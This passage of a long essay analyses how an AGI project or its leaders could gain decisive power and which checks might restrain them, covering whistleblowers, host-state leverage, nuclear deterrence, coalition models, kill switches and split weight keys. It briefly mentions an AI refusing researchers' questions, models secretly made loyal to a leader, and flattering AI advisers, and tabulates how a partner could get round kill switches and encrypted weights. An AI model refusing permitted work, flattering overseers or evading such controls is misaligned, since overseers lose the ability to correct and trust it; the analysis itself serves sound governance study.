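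Staff who cannot stop an order themselves can still become whistleblowers and tell someone who might. A Californian law that took effect in 2026 forbids large AI developers to retaliate against employees with safety responsibilities who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities, and requires the companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. This makes speaking up less risky, and one informed employee may be enough. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, so insiders could tell the public a lot. But a report achieves little if the authorities can no longer act on it, and there will be fewer insiders to make one as AI systems take over the work.

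Broad access to the best models would help staff notice a plot. If many teams can examine a new model and its training data, a leader will find it harder to make the model secretly loyal to him. Forethought therefore wants employees and independent auditors to have access to the most powerful research systems too. Broad access also raises the risk of theft, and a leader can honestly cite that risk when he restricts access. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its own employees have. These evaluators would not depend on the company for their careers, though they would still depend on it for access.

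A leader probably would not keep any of these protections once he no longer needed his staff. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but gives several reasons for hope. Other powerful people might defend rules that protect them, and a leader could not change some rules, such as the terms of a government contract, without another party's consent. Many leaders may also be willing to seize power if the chance arose, but not to dismantle safeguards to create that chance. Finally, nobody knows yet who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to support protections now.

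The point about opportunists is the most persuasive because it doesn't require a leader to act against his own interests. The last reason applies only to rules adopted early, since a leader who is clearly winning knows that the rules would constrain him.

None of these reasons addresses the most ordinary danger, that keeping people involved may greatly slow a project. If an AI system can check a training run in two minutes and human reviewers need two days, a leader with no ambition to rule anyone may drop the human review to stay ahead of a rival. The reviewers might even agree with him, although they would be giving up the power to stop the next leader.

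A protection is more likely to last if removing it requires the cooperation of the people it protects. For instance, the project could encrypt its model weights so that nobody could copy or retrain them without keys held by several employees. Dismissing those employees would not give the leader their keys. He could still train a new model from scratch on computers that the keys did not cover, so the employees would also need some control over the chips. They are much more likely to obtain it while a strike could still make the company fall behind its competitors.

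## Outside powers that might still resist

A project's leader may be able to replace his engineers with AI systems, but he can't so easily get rid of a foreign army or replace the only factory that makes the chips he needs. Even outsiders weaker than the project can constrain it if they could do it more harm than it would gain by ignoring them.

Forethought thinks the first AGI project might gain effective control of the world after an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The project would be most powerful if this progress was fast, lasted a long time and did not rely on anyone outside the project.

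### The host state

In 1944 the American retailer Montgomery Ward refused to obey a wartime labour order. President Franklin Roosevelt sent the army to seize its Chicago offices, and two soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of the building. Avery had money and lawyers but no troops. Forethought has this kind of imbalance in mind when it argues that a private company is the least likely kind of project to take over the world.

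Courts can limit the government's power to seize a company. President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. About two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back. An AGI company could also challenge a seizure in court, and a two-month delay might be enough for it to finish a decisive training run.

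A state also loses some of its power over a company as it comes to depend on that company. If the army plans its operations with the company's AI systems and the tax office runs on them, closing the company's data centres would disable part of the government, so the company would have leverage even without weapons.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 between the US defence department and Anthropic tested how much leverage a host state has today. The military was already using Claude on classified systems, and reportedly used it in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. In February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but Anthropic refused.

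On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. This barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, though other government agencies could still use it. Anthropic sued, and in August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found the designation under one law to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

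The appeals judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during a battle. The dissenting judge read the law as requiring malicious intent.

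In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request.

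So far the government has hurt Anthropic without getting what it asked for. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it has still kept its limits, and on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing. The government also depended on Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military continued to use Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

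The Pentagon acted mostly as a customer, refusing to buy from Anthropic and telling its suppliers not to buy either. It did not send soldiers to the data centres or take over the company, so the dispute is weak evidence of what a frightened government could do in an emergency. Anthropic also took its case to court, whereas people fear that a dominant project would defy the government.

In this case the company's rules restrained the government. A state strong enough to stop an AGI company from misusing its systems is also strong enough to make the company remove its safeguards, including any that protect the state's own citizens. Anyone who relies on the host state to restrain a project therefore also needs the courts and the legislature to restrain the host state.

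### Chips, electricity and factories

Foreign governments control some of what a project needs. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. An American project that lost access to both would find it hard to expand.

But an embargo stops only future deliveries. Suppose a project has a million chips, receives 50,000 more each month and needs 1.5 million to gain a decisive advantage. If foreign suppliers cut it off after three months, it will be 350,000 short. If its researchers then find a more efficient method that needs only 1.1 million, the project will already have enough. The suppliers would have to act early, while their economies were still earning a great deal from the trade and the danger was uncertain.

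Control over electricity gives faster leverage, because the host state can disconnect a data centre within minutes. A foreign government would usually have to attack the power supply. A project that builds its own power stations is harder to switch off, though soldiers can still reach the stations.

Manufacturing may slow a project down more than anything else. An AI system that designs a new weapon in an afternoon still has to get someone to build it, test it and make thousands of copies, and outsiders might notice. However, a project could use its existing data centres to break into its opponents' computers or persuade their officials to cooperate, without needing any new factories.

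### Rivals a few months behind

A competitor with similar systems is probably the outsider best able to understand what a project is doing and to defend itself. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the United States would not automatically dominate China by reaching superintelligence a week earlier. The size of the capability gap matters more than who comes first, and China would probably keep its independence if its AI remained nearly as good.

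Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if an intelligence explosion is fast enough (*The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). If AI systems squeezed ten years of ordinary progress into one, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's pace. But the rival would also be speeding up, and within three months it would have whatever the leader has now, so the leader would need to use its lead to gain control of the rival before then.

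The rival could also narrow the gap by stealing the model weights. But a rival that keeps up would not necessarily protect anyone else. Two dominant projects could agree to leave each other alone, and each could then ignore its own board.

### Could a project escape nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear weapons let a weak state threaten a much stronger one. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot push Russia very far on matters Russia considers vital. Once each side can destroy the other's cities, they say, the outcome of a dispute depends more on who will accept more risk of war than on who has more weapons.

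This protection depends on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to remove it: destroying all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or building defences that stop the missiles. Patell and Guest add that the attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. They use Coates's definition of decisive strategic advantage, and report that Coates thinks powerful AI is unlikely to provide one because the technical conditions are too demanding.

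Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to destroy. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Some are so quiet that they have collided with each other. One surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine at the same time.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the temptation to try. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike destroys every weapon, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not. Leaving aside the cost of preparing the attack, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth at least

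*D*(1 − *π*)/*π*.

The table applies this to an imaginary enemy with ten submarines at sea. It sets *D* at 1,000 and assumes that the attacker finds each submarine independently of the others.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten | Smallest prize worth attacking for |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1,868 |
| 95% | 60% | 670 |
| 99% | 90% | 106 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 10 |

If dominance is worth 100 to the attacker, even a 99% chance of finding each submarine is not quite enough to justify an attack. A leader who values dominance at 2,000 would attack at 90%, so deterrence also depends on who the leader is.

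In practice, the chances of finding each submarine would not be independent, because a single breakthrough in sensors might reveal them all, or a single type of decoy might hide them all. The attacker would also have to trust a system it had never used in war. A president might not believe an AI system's report that it had found everything, even if the report was correct. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, notes in a summary that nobody can test a first strike on the actual target.

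The strongest doubts about deterrence concern speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect states to respond to better sensors with jamming and decoys, but these take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. A paper published by OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the sensors would be about as good as navies might otherwise have expected in 2130, long after those submarines were due to retire.

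Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise argues that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. There is some precedent for a temporary weakness in a nuclear deterrent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very sudden jump in AI could change their conclusion.

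*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* simply assumes that whoever gets AGI first faces no second strike, and its bleak view of the AGI race depends heavily on that assumption. An advantage that complete cannot be ruled out, but a project would have to solve several very hard problems at once, faster than its opponents could respond. It seems more likely that, for a long period, a project could defeat most opponents but would still fear a few nuclear powers.

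During that period, nuclear weapons would protect the states that have them and perhaps their allies, but they would do little to protect a project's own board or the citizens of its host state. American missiles deterred the Soviet Union from attacking the United States, but they did not protect Soviet dissidents from the KGB. A leader who took over a nuclear-armed host state would also gain its arsenal, which would give other countries a strong reason to leave him alone.

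### Attacking before it is too late

Outsiders who expect to lose their leverage may use it while they still have it. In Powell's model, a war that destroys 20% of the benefits is worth starting only to prevent a shift of more than 25 percentage points. If sabotage could prevent the shift permanently and destroyed only 2%, a shift of just over 2 points would be enough to justify it. But sabotage rarely has a permanent effect. Engineers can repair a data centre, so the attacker would have to keep sabotaging it.

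Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the threat of sabotage could deter every state from seeking dominance. They also suggest building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

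Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the same fear but conclude that, instead of racing, states should agree not to build superintelligence and verify that nobody is doing so. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Rivals would then have reason to attack a project unless they did not understand its importance, did not know about it, or thought they could still win the race. An attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, but the war could escalate anyway.

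One view is that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would rather hold back if it could be sure that the others would too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), finds that states have good reason to accelerate whenever they think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks. If each state would then race whatever the others did, verification would not be enough, because a state that was sure its rival had stopped might still want to go ahead. It would also need to fear a penalty, which sabotage might provide. Verification and the threat of sabotage could therefore support each other, with inspectors detecting breaches and the threat deterring them.

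Both depend on rivals noticing the danger in time and agreeing on what should trigger a response. A training run for a dangerous system may look much like one for a commercial product.

Other researchers doubt that states would attack. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme and Zachary Burdette and colleagues, who think AI probably won't cause a major war, at the other. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily, because armies adapt to their enemies. Policymakers who agreed would have little reason to attack first, but a government that wrongly believed AGI would be decisive might still do so. Patell and Guest also cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American power. A foreign state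 might therefore attack a private company because it feared the company's government.

The threat of a foreign attack may stop someone from building AGI, but it is a poor way to make a project obey its charter. A government that bombs a data centre would be protecting itself, and may not care whether the project's safety committee approved the training run. The threat also gives the project's leader a legitimate reason for secrecy, which could leave the directors less informed.

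### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

From August 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. According to official American figures, it had 9 of them in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Each early bomb took about 40 people more than two days to assemble, and in 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly on the atomic bomb while it lasted. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any untrusted country's capacity to build the bomb before that country could become a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. The American government instead proposed international control at the United Nations in the Baruch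 Plan of 1946. Under the plan, the United States would have given up its bombs only after an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and rejected the plan.

Truman did not attack, partly because an attack might not have worked. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops would still have been able to overrun western Europe, so America's allies would have suffered even if it had won. The United States had also sent most of its soldiers home, and voters did not want another war.

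Moral reluctance mattered too. In 1948 Truman told his advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. His reluctance is hard to separate from the military problems, since he never had to decide whether to use an arsenal that would certainly have won a war.

The atomic monopoly did not give the United States much power to compel the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on eastern Europe and, in June 1948, blockaded West Berlin. The Americans sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but these could not carry atomic bombs. They broke the blockade with an airlift of food and coal.

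The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the following month, helped by spies such as Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos. American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion, but some senior officials still refused to believe that the monopoly was over, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The paper predicts that advances in AI will be much harder to detect.

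The United States therefore had a weapon that nobody else could match but no decisive strategic advantage, because it could neither impose its will on the Soviet Union nor prevent a Soviet bomb. This is only moderate evidence about AGI. America needed huge plants and years of work to go from 9 bombs to 170, whereas a project could copy a finished AI system onto every suitable chip it owned within hours. But the project would still need weapons or sabotage that worked the first time to disarm a nuclear power, and it might also have to find nuclear submarines, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1949.

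## Partners who can restrain one another

If several governments built AGI together, they might become too powerful for any outsider to resist, but each would still have to deal with the others. The project could dominate the world without any one partner controlling it, and a partner that wanted to ignore the charter would need the others to let it.

How long the partnership lasts depends on what the partners could do to each other. Once they have no outsiders to fear, some may try to force out the rest and keep everything.

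### Why three partners may be safer than two

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled this temptation in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), published in its final version as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each member of a ruling group has a certain strength, such as a number of soldiers. In the simplest version, any members who together have more than half the group's strength can expel the rest, who lose everything and never return. Those who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their strength. Each member therefore wants above all to avoid expulsion, and then to share with partners whose combined strength is as small as possible.

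Members cannot make binding promises to one another. Two members who expel a third may promise to stop there, but the stronger can turn on the weaker the next day.

A group is stable if no smaller group inside it is both stable and strong enough to expel the rest. This depends on which smaller groups are stable, so one can apply the definition to the smallest groups first and work upwards.

1. A single ruler is stable, because nobody is left to expel him.
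2. Two partners of unequal strength are not stable, because the stronger has more than half and expels the weaker.
3. Suppose three partners have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. An expulsion takes more than 6, so any two of them could expel the third. But every pair would end with its stronger member ruling alone, so its weaker member refuses to take part. All three stay.

| Partners' strengths | Strength needed to expel | Who remains | Reason |
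|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | More than 6 | All three | The weaker member of any pair would be the next victim |
| 3, 4, 8 | More than 7.5 | The partner with 8 | It needs no help |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | More than 11 | The partners with 3, 4 and 5 | They have 12 together, and none of them could then rule alone |

In the last row, the partner with 10 can't find an ally. Even in a coalition with the partners that have 4 and 5, it would hold 10 of the combined 19 and could expel them both afterwards. It would be safer if it were much weaker. If it had 4.5, the partners with 3 and 4 would prefer it as an ally to the partner with 5, and would expel that partner instead.

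Larger groups follow the same logic. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when members are roughly equal in strength, only groups of certain sizes, such as 1, 3, 7 or 15, are stable. Four roughly equal partners would shrink to three, because three of them can expel the fourth without fearing that one of them will be expelled next. Among seven, three are too few to expel the rest, and any group of four, five or six would break up again, so all seven stay.

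Roman history only partly fits the model. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus dominated Rome together until Crassus died in 53 BC, and within four years the other two were at war. But the later alliance between Octavian, Antony and Lepidus broke down while all three were alive. In 36 BC Octavian persuaded Lepidus's soldiers to desert to him. Antony had a selfish reason to defend Lepidus, but he was away fighting the Parthians. Octavian defeated Antony at Actium five years later.

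Antony's failure points to a limit of the model, whose players always see a betrayal coming and can respond in time. In an AGI project, one partner might learn that another had taken over a shared data centre only after losing the power to object.

### When one partner grows faster

The balance depends on relative strength. If partners with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 all become ten times stronger, they can restrain each other as well as before. But if the strongest grows by 30% a year and the others by 10%, after just over two years it is stronger than the other two combined and can expel them both, even though all three have become more powerful and none has broken a rule.

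The other two may foresee this and still do nothing. They could expel the leader while they are strong enough, but the partner with 4 would then rule alone, so the partner with 3 would lose its place either way. They would do better to agree early that no partner may control more than, say, 40% of the project's computing power, and to withhold chips from any partner that exceeds the limit.

One partner's decline can be as dangerous as another's growth. If the weakest of the three fell from 3 to below 1, the partner with 5 would be stronger than the other two combined. The middle partner therefore has a selfish reason to support the weakest one through a crisis.

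Partners in an AGI project could gain power at very different rates. The partner that hosts the main research site might be the first to use each new system, and could apply it to its own weapons or industry before the others learned what the system could do. A partner can also gain strength by bringing in allies. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on why dictators give loyal people posts that call for competent ones. A dominant partner would have a similar reason to admit small countries that depended on it.

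### Votes in a coalition of democracies

Forethought's case for a coalition of democracies rests partly on this kind of mutual restraint. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes a detailed plan. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban large training runs outside the project unless it approved them.

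Each country's votes would depend on its share of the equity. The United States would have 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the project's rules, whether or not they joined, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that limiting the other countries' influence to a few decisions would make the plan more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic.

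The two-thirds vote might restrain the United States less than it seems to. Companies could buy equity but would get no votes. If they bought all of the 23%, or if nobody had bought it yet, the United States would have 52 of the other 77 points, or 67.5%. That would be enough to win the vote alone if the project counted only those points. The limit on the United States would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, since any four could block a major decision.

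Forethought would fix each country's voting weight in advance. If votes depended on population, a country could take control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, or by having many more children with the help of artificial wombs and robot carers. One vote per country would avoid this but would give around 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights might eventually bear little relation to population.

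Fixed voting weights could stop matching the partners' actual strength. If three partners have fixed votes of 3, 4 and 5 that initially match their strength, and the third partner's strength then rises to 8, it still can't win a vote alone, but it is stronger than the other two combined and could act without their votes.

Forethought also argues that the median leader of a group of democracies is much less likely to want to be a dictator than a single leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting this, the chance that at least five of them do is about 0.1%. But if the United States can take ordinary decisions alone, the relevant chance for those decisions is still 10%. The leaders' ambitions also may not be independent, since many democracies have weakened at the same time.

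A coalition led by one giant looks more like the group with strengths of 3, 4 and 8 than the one with 3, 4 and 5. Making China a full partner might improve the balance, but Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder. Forethought is also reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition. These figures are weak evidence about what governments would do with AGI, but they give some reason to think a more balanced coalition would be less committed to democracy.

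### What each partner holds

Britain once had a veto over the American atomic bomb. At Quebec in 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, but the Americans had the factories and the finished weapons. In 1946 Congress banned sharing atomic secrets with other countries. Most of its members had never heard of the agreement. Britain gave up its veto in January 1948.

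Britain got more influence from its uranium ore and its own bombs than from its veto. When it gave up the veto, the Americans offered some technical information in return because they badly wanted Britain's share of the ore the two countries had been buying together from the Belgian Congo. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

An AGI project's partners could likewise hold things that would give them actual power as well as votes.

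| What a partner holds | What it could do | How a stronger partner might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A kill switch for a data centre in another country | Shut the site down | Disconnect the switch before seizing the site |
| Part of the key to the encrypted model weights | Refuse to unlock the model | Copy the weights while the model is running, or train a new model |
| A copy of the model and enough computers to run it | Continue independently and defend itself | Build far more computers |
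| Supplies that others need, such as chipmaking machines | Stop deliveries | Build up a stockpile first |

Under Forethought's proposal, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted weights, if technically feasible, and at least two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the model. Forethought proposes these two measures specifically to prevent the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI. Half the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

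Kill switches can also endanger the project. If any of nine governments could shut it down alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or to extort a concession, the project would have about a 17% chance of being shut down each year. Requiring several governments to act together would make accidents rarer, but it would also give a host more time to disconnect the switches.

Splitting the weights prevents any small group from unlocking the model, but it leaves each partner with a fragment that is useless if the project collapses. A complete copy would let a partner keep working after a collapse, though every extra copy gives thieves another target and makes it easier for a partner to retrain the model secretly. Complete copies seem better for restraining a powerful host, provided their holders have enough computers to use them.

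Forethought's half-and-half division of computing power leaves little margin. In the coalition model, a partner can expel the others only if it has more than half the total strength, and any military data centres the United States kept outside the project could put it over that threshold. The other half might also be spread across eight countries, which would have to coordinate quickly to use it.

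If one partner hosted the whole project, its army would surround all the computers, and the technicians would live under its laws. The other partners would depend on that government's goodwill or on whatever they could still do from outside.

### Intelsat's interim terms

Forethought's plan takes its structure from Intelsat, which a group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to build a global satellite network. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the founding treaty. The United States began with 61% of the votes, and a limit on newcomers' votes kept its share from ever falling below about 50.6%, but on fourteen kinds of decision it needed partners with at least another 12.5%. If the members failed to agree within 60 days on certain urgent matters, such as contracts and launches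 for the first satellites, it needed only another 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not prevent them.

The Europeans accepted these terms because they were temporary. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position when the members renegotiated. The Americans wanted control over the early technical choices and were willing to give up influence later.

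The treaty set 1 January 1970 as the target for permanent terms but kept the interim terms in force until the members replaced them, so delay suited the United States. A participant in the negotiations recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that the key issue was how far the Americans would agree to end their dominance, and thought this was one reason the talks took so long. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) records that the permanent terms took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. They limited the United States to 40% of the votes, and the American company that had run the system later lost that role.

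The United States could have kept stalling, but it needed its partners. A transatlantic satellite call requires a ground station at each end, and any member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice. France and West Germany were already developing their own satellite. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* includes Intelsat among its cases and argues that competition between international institutions explains why some accept fundamental change more readily than others.

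An AGI project might face none of these pressures when its deadline arrives. Forethought's draft treaty requires permanent terms within five years of AGI's development, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The leading partner's advantage might have grown by then, which Forethought recognises would make the United States less willing to trade away later influence. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments against a partner with a decisive strategic advantage.

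Forethought points out that the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites, because it needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. But this dependence may end sooner than it did for satellites. Intelsat needed foreign ground stations for every international call, whereas a country that already has enough chips can run an AI system without further help from the countries that supplied them.

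Forethought wants to wait because AGI could help people design a better system of world government. This is a good reason to postpone the details of a constitution, but the partners should divide the data centres, keys and copies before anyone has AGI. They should also avoid Intelsat's rule that the old terms continue until new ones take effect. If the talks failed, the project could instead lose its authority to train larger models, which would give the strongest partner a reason not to stall. Each partner could keep running the copy it already had.

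### People outside the bargain

Russia, Prussia and Austria each feared the other two, but this did nothing to protect the Poles. The three powers maintained a balance of power in eastern Europe partly by dividing Poland among themselves. In 1772 each took some territory so that none gained too much on the others, and by 1795 they had taken the whole country.

The partners in an AGI project could make a similar bargain. Their leaders might agree to let each other use the project's systems to crush opposition at home, or to divide up the resources of countries too weak to object. Fear of being expelled from the project could even help keep each partner to the bargain.

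A higher voting threshold makes collusion harder but obstruction easier. If unlocking the model takes six of nine founders, six have to collude to misuse it and four can block its use. With a threshold of eight, eight have to collude, but any two could block a good decision or demand payment for their consent.

Forethought proposes offering outsiders a share of the profits, access to some models, and promises to respect their sovereignty. The profits would give the partners' rivals less reason to sabotage the project. The promises would be hard to enforce against a project that dominated everyone outside it, unless some partner took the outsiders' side.

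A partner might protect countries outside the project for selfish reasons. If it feared expulsion, it could want strong allies among them, just as a king who feared his barons might want the support of the towns. It would then have a reason to share technology with those countries and oppose attacks on them. But this would protect countries only to the extent that they were useful as allies, so one with nothing to offer would get little protection.

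The citizens of partner countries would have a similar problem. Forethought notes that sharing the benefits within each country might be necessary to stop governments from dominating everyone else at home. Control of the project could need to be shared within each country too. If every key belongs to a president or prime minister, a few leaders can agree among themselves to unlock the model. Each country could instead give half of its key to the government and half to a legislative committee on which the opposition had a veto. The leaders would then need their domestic opponents' consent to unlock the model, though this would protect the opponents only while they were free to refuse.

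## Checks a dominant project would keep for its own benefit

Once a leader's opponents can no longer refuse him, he can drop any limit that only they enforced, but he may keep some because they are useful to him. The legal theorist Stephen Holmes argues in *Passions and Constraint* (1995) that a limited government can be more powerful than an unlimited one. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (2012), he uses borrowing as an example, since a government with a reputation for repaying its debts can borrow more, as England's did. He concludes in *Lineages of the Rule of Law* that rulers will accept more or less restraint as their goals and calculations change, which historians can test.

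A decisive strategic advantage would change those calculations a great deal. A king who repays merchants so that they will lend to him again loses that reason to repay them if he discovers a gold mine, but he still wants to know whether his ministers are stealing the gold. Similarly, some benefits of restraint come from other people's willingness to help, which a dominant project may not need, but other benefits would be worth having even if the project needed nobody's help.

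### Finding out about mistakes

Jean Bodin, a French jurist of the sixteenth century, is an unlikely defender of limits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin*, he was convinced that France could recover from its religious wars only under a sovereign with absolute and indivisible power. But on Holmes's reading, which a review of *Passions and Constraint* summarises, Bodin wanted the king to tie his own hands because this would make him stronger, not out of moral scruple. (Tessarolo and Arum disagree with the usual picture of Bodin. They argue that he placed sovereigns under a universal legal order with enforceable limits. A project with a decisive advantage would have nobody above it to enforce them.)

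In *Can Constitutions Think?*, Holmes describes Bodin's observation that the king could not easily find out what his agents in the provinces were doing in his name. A second set of officials sent to watch them might have been just as unreliable. But members of the Estates General, the assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, could complain about royal agents without fear of punishment, so the king heard about abuses from people who had good reason to report them.

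Holmes thinks this explains much of what constitutions are for. People dislike admitting their own mistakes but are happy to point out other people's, so a good constitution gives people who did not make a decision the power to correct it. He cites Max Weber, who argued in 1917 that Bismarck had left Germany with a parliament too weak to discover what officials were deciding, and that German policy had suffered for decades as a result.

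A leader whom nobody can overthrow might still make mistakes, such as approving a faulty vaccine or misjudging whether his next AI system will obey him. He therefore has a reason to keep critics even if no rival can match any of his capabilities, but only to listen to them, not to obey them. In Book III of *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), Bodin insists that a royal council should advise and never command, because councillors who could carry out their own advice would be the real rulers. He also warns that subjects despise edicts issued against the council's advice, and that this contempt leads to rebellion, but a dominant project would have no rebellion to fear.

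Weber's account gives the leader some reason to grant critics real power. Weber thought the Reichstag attracted few talented people because it could not do anything. A safety committee that the leader always ignored might likewise attract people who had nothing useful to tell him.

Even so, a ruler may not want information he badly needs. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote privately to Mao Zedong about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise the country rapidly. Local officials were greatly exaggerating harvests, and the state was taking grain that peasants needed to live. Mao denounced Peng and replaced him. Other officials became more afraid to report the truth, the campaign continued, and tens of millions of people died in the famine. Mao himself did not go hungry, and an absolute ruler has less reason to correct a mistake when other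 people suffer for it.

AI advisers could probably replace most of what the Estates General gave the king. They could read every report in the organisation, and the leader could have one system look for flaws in another's plan. But whoever trains an adviser can turn it into a flatterer, even by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it made the model agree with users too readily. If a leader retrained his advisers whenever they annoyed him, they would soon tell him only what he wanted to hear.

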